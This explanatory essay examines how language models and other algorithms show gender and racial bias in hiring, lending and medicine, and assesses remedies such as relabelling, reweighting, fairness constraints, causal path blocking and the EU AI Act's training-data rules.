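The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Assertive, stereotypically masculine language in the advertisements lowered the models' scores for women, and language about cooperation partly reversed this. Coded language that hinted at excluding some groups had a much larger effect, lowering the scores of non-white candidates.

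These models were explicitly given each candidate's race or sex, and the effects depended mainly on that label. Most real résumés contain a name but no such label, which may partly explain the different results. The details around an application can also affect which group a model favours. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported in 2025 that when they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, several leading models favoured black over white and female over male candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

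Audits that hold the résumé fixed can miss what happens when a model writes one. Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT produce nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, most of them for people with specified names. With a woman's name, the imaginary applicant was on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience. (ChatGPT's letters of recommendation in Bohren and colleagues' experiment put women at a disadvantage in a similar way.)

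ChatGPT then scored the résumés. Older applicants generally scored higher, and each year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's on a 100-point scale. That difference adds up to only 1.2 points over 30 years, and among young applicants, women scored higher. The missing year of experience may be the more serious problem, because someone who uses the draft could carry it into an application that another recruiter reads.

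Even a small bias can do more harm if every employer uses the same model. Human recruiters differ, so an applicant whom one of them dislikes can usually try another. Suppose five employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, about 3% of people who apply to all five will be rejected by all of them, but if all five use one model that always gives a person the same answer, 50% will. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that different models can cause this problem too, because their biases are correlated, and that the resulting exclusion affects some groups more than others.

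The direction of the bias found in these audits has changed between versions of the same company's models, so last year's audit may not apply to the model an employer now uses to screen applications. It is safer to test the current version with the actual job advertisement and the decision it will make.

### Whether a model can be prejudiced

None of these experiments shows that a model dislikes anyone. By Allport's definition, a model that rates people lower because of their dialect therefore discriminates without being prejudiced, like the clerk who applies the bank's minimum loan size. Garcia's account of racism as ill will, or a lack of proper concern, seems to lead to the same answer, unless the people who built or used the model had either attitude.

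The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in "The Structure of Bias" (2020) that a bias need not be a belief. Suppose someone meets an elderly man and concludes that he is bad with computers. They may consciously or unconsciously believe that old people are bad with computers. Or they may have no such belief, only a habit of moving from the thought that someone is old to the thought that they are bad with computers. Johnson counts the person as biased in all three cases, because they go from the same sort of information to the same sort of conclusion.

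In "Algorithmic Bias" (2020), Johnson applies this account to computer programs. A simple program might classify each new person by looking up the most similar people in its records. If most of the elderly people in those records were bad with computers, it will classify the next elderly person that way too, although no line of its code contains the stereotype. On this view, a language model can be biased whether or not it has beliefs.

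This is a convincing account of bias, but it doesn't show that a model can be prejudiced. Most definitions of prejudice that Greenwald and Pettigrew collected require a negative attitude or evaluation, and a habit of inference can exist without either. Stephan and Stephan's definition, a negative evaluation of a social group, comes closest to fitting a model, since a model can produce low ratings. But the definition doesn't settle whether those ratings are the model's own evaluations, in the way that a manager's opinion is the manager's own.

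Johnson's account could also become circular. If every unequal decision counts as proof that a model is biased, then saying that it rejected someone because of its bias explains nothing. Bias can help explain a decision only if the same tendency appears in different tasks. Hofmann and colleagues found such a tendency: models described speakers of the dialect less favourably and gave them worse jobs and verdicts. But the models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* gave women higher ratings and more jobs but less money, which doesn't look much like a single attitude towards women.

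People can be inconsistent too. Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, describes an imaginary professor called Juliet who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is always a little surprised when a black student says something clever. He thinks it is wrong to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't, because a belief is a pattern of dispositions and she has only part of this one. The same view fits a model that rejects a stereotype when asked about it but follows it when assigning jobs. Reporting what the model does in each task is more accurate than looking for a real opinion behind its answers.

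Courts have not needed to decide whether software itself can be prejudiced. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Lin considered what Workday intended its software to do, but she did not have to address that question.

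## What can be corrected in the data, and what cannot

An employer that finds discrimination in its records can predict a different outcome, collect missing data, discard or reweight existing data, or restrict the model. Each remedy fixes only some faults. Most also depend on how much of the gap between groups is real, which the employer usually cannot learn from its own records.

### Better labels and newer records

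Changing the label can fix a poor proxy, as when Obermeyer and colleagues replaced medical spending with chronic conditions. This works only if the new label measures every group about equally well. An employer that replaces managers' ratings with sales figures gains little if the same managers assign the best customers.

An institution can fill in missing labels by collecting outcomes for people it would have refused. Suppose a bank is about to refuse 1,000 applicants and instead lends to 100 of them, chosen at random. If 80 repay, the bank can estimate that about 80% of the 1,000 would have repaid, give or take eight points. When it trains its next model, it should count each of these borrowers ten times, because each represents ten applicants.

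The other 20 borrowers cost the bank money and now have a default on their records, so the experiment harms some of the people it is meant to help. A court could hardly run such an experiment on defendants it thinks are dangerous. The bank also has to offer its usual terms, since a higher interest rate would itself cause some defaults. And if applicants have low incomes because employers discriminated against them, the new labels will accurately record any defaults that result.

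Dropping old records helps if people used to record outcomes unfairly and have stopped, but it also shrinks the sample. Suppose a company has ten years of performance ratings, covering 900 majority and 100 minority workers a year, and managers were unfair to the minority in the first eight years. Keeping only the last two years cuts the minority ratings from 1,000 to 200. If about half of each group deserves a good rating, the typical random error in the estimate for the minority rises from 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points, compared with a rise from 0.5 to 1.2 for the majority.

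Dropping the old ratings reduces the average squared error if they understated the minority's share of good ratings by more than about four points. If they understated it by two points, the company would do better to keep them. The company therefore has to know roughly how unfair its managers were. It could estimate this by comparing the old ratings with the new ones, but some of the change may come from workers getting better at the job.

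Nor does a recent file contain only recent discrimination, since people's work histories can go back decades.

### Reweighting

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a way to remove a gap from the training data without changing any entry. The learning algorithm counts some records more heavily than others. A record from group *g* with label *y* gets the weight

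w = P(*g*) P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this group and label if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually do. Suppose a hospital has files on 50 people from group A and 50 from group B, and its doctors have recorded kidney disease in 30 people from group A and 10 from group B.

| | People in the file | Weight | Weighted number |
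|---|---|---|---|
| A, recorded as ill | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |
| A, recorded as healthy | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| B, recorded as ill | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| B, recorded as healthy | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |

Both groups now have a weighted illness rate of 40%. Whether this is an improvement depends on who was really ill. The doctors may have diagnosed ten healthy people in group A and missed ten sick people in group B, so that the true rate was 40% in each. Or the diagnoses may all be correct. The next table gives the average squared error in both cases for a model whose only input is each person's group.

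| | True rates are 40% and 40% | True rates are 60% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model (scores of 60% and 20%) | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Reweighted model (scores of 40% and 40%) | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Reweighting is right if the gap came from the doctors and wrong if it came from the disease.

In an intermediate case, the doctors missed 20 cases in group B, and the true rate is 60% in both groups. Reweighting then correctly makes the scores equal, but they are too low because the method doesn't change the overall share of positive labels. That may not matter to a hospital that only has to decide which patients to see first.

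Kamiran and Calders state the assumption openly. One of their examples is a survey in which one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, so patients around Eindhoven appear unusually anxious. Someone who removes the difference is assuming that interviewers vary more than cities do. That seems reasonable for anxiety in Eindhoven, but not for lung disease in a mining town, where the rate may really be higher.

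They also tested several methods on US census records, using models that predicted who had a high income. An ordinary model put men in the high-income class 16.5 percentage points more often than women, and deleting the column for sex left the gap at 16.7. Duplicating some borderline records and deleting others, a method related to reweighting, cut the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

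The accuracy figures compare the model's predictions with the original labels. If those labels were wrong, some of the measured drop in accuracy did not make the model worse. But the men in the census did earn more than the women, so the corrected model predicted people's actual incomes slightly less well. It might still be better at predicting what women would have earned with equal treatment.

### When a fairness constraint recovers the truth

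Instead of changing the data, a developer can require the model to meet a fairness condition. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this can make the model more accurate when the labels are biased, although people usually expect it to reduce accuracy.

The condition is equal opportunity, which means the model accepts the same share of people with positive labels in each group. Suppose a company has 800 workers from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group did well on an entrance test, and 75% of the high scorers but only 25% of the low scorers are good workers. The best rule is therefore to hire high scorers from both groups. But managers have recorded 80% of group B's good workers as bad, so only 15 of its 100 high scorers have a positive label.

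| Rule | Meets the condition? | Mistakes according to the file | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire high scorers from A, nobody from B | No | 220 | 300 |
| Hire high scorers from both | Yes | 290 | 250 |
| Hire nobody | Yes | 420 | 500 |

Without the condition, the algorithm picks the rule with the fewest recorded mistakes, which rejects everyone in group B. With the condition, it could reject everyone in B only by also rejecting everyone in A, which would add far too many mistakes because A is large and correctly labelled. The best rule meets the condition even in the biased file, because it accepts 75% of the recorded good workers in each group: 300 of 400 in A and 15 of 20 in B.

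The company does not need to know how many workers its managers mislabelled. Blum and Stangl show that, with unlimited data, the method works for any amount of mislabelling short of 100%, if group B makes up no more than a quarter of the people and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time. It also works if some of B's records are missing.

Other fairness conditions do worse because they can rule out the best rule. Equalized odds also requires the model to accept people with negative labels at the same rate in both groups. The best rule violates this, accepting 25% of them in A but 47% in B, because many B workers labeled "bad" are good. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. It rules out the best rule if half of B's good workers are missing from the file, because that rule then selects a smaller share of B's remaining records than of A's.

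Reweighting can repair mislabelled or missing records, but it can fail when a file has both faults. Suppose a quarter of the workers in each group are good. Group B has 120 workers, and managers label 15 of its 30 good workers as bad. The company has also lost the records of 60 of the group's 90 bad workers. The file now lists 15 of the remaining 60 workers as good, a rate of 25%, the same as in group A. This leaves no gap for reweighting to correct, even though half of B's good workers are mislabelled, so equal rates don't prove that a file is fair.

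The proof assumes that the groups really have equal rates of good workers and that managers mislabel good workers at random. If managers overlooked good work only among low scorers, where they could use a poor test result as an excuse, the best rule would accept 94% of B's recorded good workers and 75% of A's, so the condition would rule it out. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to many other kinds of data, but still assumes that the most accurate model is fair to begin with. These results are a strong reason to try a constraint when there is independent evidence that the groups are alike, but only a weak reason when there is no such evidence.

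### Choosing which paths to block

Sometimes people agree that part of a gap is unfair and want to remove only that part. Causal methods try to do this by tracing how group membership affects an outcome.

The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes in 1973. The statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues found that most of the gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs directly from sex to admission, and another path goes through the choice of department. Someone who thinks applicants choose freely will block only the direct arrow, but a person who believes schools steer girls away from mathematics may want to block both.

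In an invented example of blocking, an employer's old scoring system gives women 10 points fewer than men on average. Women lose 3 of those points because recruiters mark them down for being women, 4 because they have two years' less experience, at 2 points a year, and 3 because of their fields of study. To block the path through experience, the employer scores each woman as if she had two more years of it.

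| Paths blocked | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 10 points |
| Direct | 7 points |
| Direct and experience | 3 points |
| Direct, experience and field of study | 0 points |

All four rows use the same data and the same diagram. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, in "Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" (2017), call a factor "resolving" if we accept its influence as non-discriminatory. The term is useful, but someone still has to decide which influences to accept. For example, we can't use more data on mothers to settle whether an employer may count work experience when women have lost some of it while raising children, because that is a moral question.

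The method has factual problems too. The diagram may leave out a cause. Two years is also an average, so a woman who never took a break gets the same credit as one who took five years off. In "What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?" (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a more fundamental objection. They argue that sex is partly made up of social expectations, such as who studies what, so a diagram that treats these as separate effects of sex misdescribes it. They may be right, but a court or an employer still has to decide which differences to count, and a diagram at least shows which ones they chose.

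### What archivists do differently

Most of these remedies require knowing how the data came about, and often nobody wrote that down. Jo and Gebru (2019) suggest in *Lessons from Archives* that dataset builders should learn from archivists, who have been selecting records about other people for much longer.

Archivists start with a mission statement about what to document, while machine-learning researchers often start with whatever is easy to download. The Schlesinger Library, for example, exists to document women's lives, and its staff look for material that does. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about eight million documents, chosen because Reddit users had linked to them in posts with at least three net upvotes.

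At the Hoover Archives, committees set the mission and a more detailed collection policy. Professional curators then judge whether a group of documents is worth keeping, and others sort the group item by item and may discard items that are irrelevant or raise privacy concerns. Archivists record these decisions as well as the contents. Some communities run their own archives and choose their own labels, which matters because official labels change. The US census offered three racial categories in 1860 and eight in 1890.

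This takes time and money, and archives have failed too. Until the 1960s, they mostly kept the papers of governments and elites. Documentation doesn't correct a label either. Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, point out that careful paperwork can meet a procedural requirement without making one kind of data as fair as another. But a note on who examined each patient, and why, would help the hospital find out whether its doctors had missed cases in group B, which reweighting cannot do.

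### Does cleaning a record destroy evidence?

Some people object to correcting historical data at all, because the bias is evidence of what happened. Jo and Gebru mention that Gestapo officers burned their records at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution. An employer who corrected its records with better intentions could also destroy some evidence of discrimination. Kamiran and Calders describe a method called massaging, which changes labels until the gap disappears. In the hospital's file, it would relabel ten people in group A as healthy and ten in group B as ill. Anyone who later read the file would find no sign that the doctors had treated the groups differently.

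Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that bias can help developers find weak measurements and hidden assumptions. Developers who remove the bias before asking what caused it may leave the cause in place.

This is a good reason not to overwrite the only copy, but it doesn't rule out correction. A developer can put weights in a separate column, or massage a copy of the data and log every change. A historian studying how newspapers described immigrants in 1910 needs the original text, including the insults, but a bank deciding on a loan does not.

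### Changing a language model's text or its later training

Developers can change the text that a language model first learns from, or train the model further. Removing text can have lasting effects. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents related to biological weapons. The resulting models withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the subject as models with safeguards added later.

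Stereotypes are harder to filter out because they are spread across ordinary writing. A truthful article about a female nurse slightly strengthens the association between women and nursing, but it contains no false sentence to delete. Crude filters also remove text they shouldn't. The word list used to filter C4, for example, removed many pages in African American English.

Leaving offensive text in the training data may even make models easier to correct. In "When Bad Data Leads to Good Models" (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to the training text of small models. These models produced more toxic language at first, but they had also learned a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress. After correction, they had a better balance between low toxicity and general ability than models trained on clean text.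 Because the study tested for toxic language rather than bias in decisions such as hiring, it is only indirect evidence about discrimination.

Later training is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it may fix only what the developers thought to test. Human feedback improved what GPT-3.5 wrote about African Americans but did little to improve its judgements of people who used their dialect. Instructions are even less effective. In their 2025 study of hiring, Karvonen and Marks found that telling models not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once they added realistic details about the company. Altering the models' internal signals for race and sex while the models read each application worked better, usually cutting the gaps between groups to below one percentage point.

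Later training may also be why the newer models in "Can LLMs Hire Fairly?" (2026) did not favour white applicants. But that audit tested finished models, so it cannot separate the effect of later training from that of the text.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates the training data of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must document where the data came from and state their assumptions about what it is supposed to measure. They must also look for gaps and for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs, as in predictive policing. They must then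 take appropriate measures against any they find.

The Act requires the developer to write down an assumption that people usually leave unstated, and others can then challenge it. It does not specify whether the hospital should believe its diagnoses.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

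Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and remain exempt as long as it made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

One part, the new Article 4a, has applied since July 2026. It lets developers of AI systems and organisations that use them process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Sensitive data here includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The processing is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The old rule covered only developers of high-risk systems. National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection bodies had asked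 in January that the permission be kept narrow.

Two of the safeguards have drawbacks. Nobody may pass the data to other parties, which seems to make an independent audit harder. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so a later investigator may find a written explanation of why it needed data on people's ethnicity, but not the data itself.

### The column that repair needs

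Reweighting, equal opportunity and causal methods all require data on who belongs to which group. Kamiran and Calders's weights use this data only during training, so the finished model can score applicants without it, but someone still has to collect it.

The law often discourages recording race or using it to correct a model. US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants about their race, but lenders offering most other kinds of credit generally may not. An American employer that uses race to correct a model also risks a claim of disparate treatment, and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact gives it less reason to look for a racial gap. People have good reasons to be wary of records of race, which have helped governments to persecute minorities. But a bank that does not know its applicants' race cannot check whether its model treats racial groups differently.

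Some organisations guess race from surnames and addresses instead. Even fairly good guesses make the correction less effective. If the hospital had misclassified 10% of each group, the 40-point gap in its file would look like 32 points. Reweighting by the guessed groups would make them look equal but leave a gap of about 16 points between the real groups.
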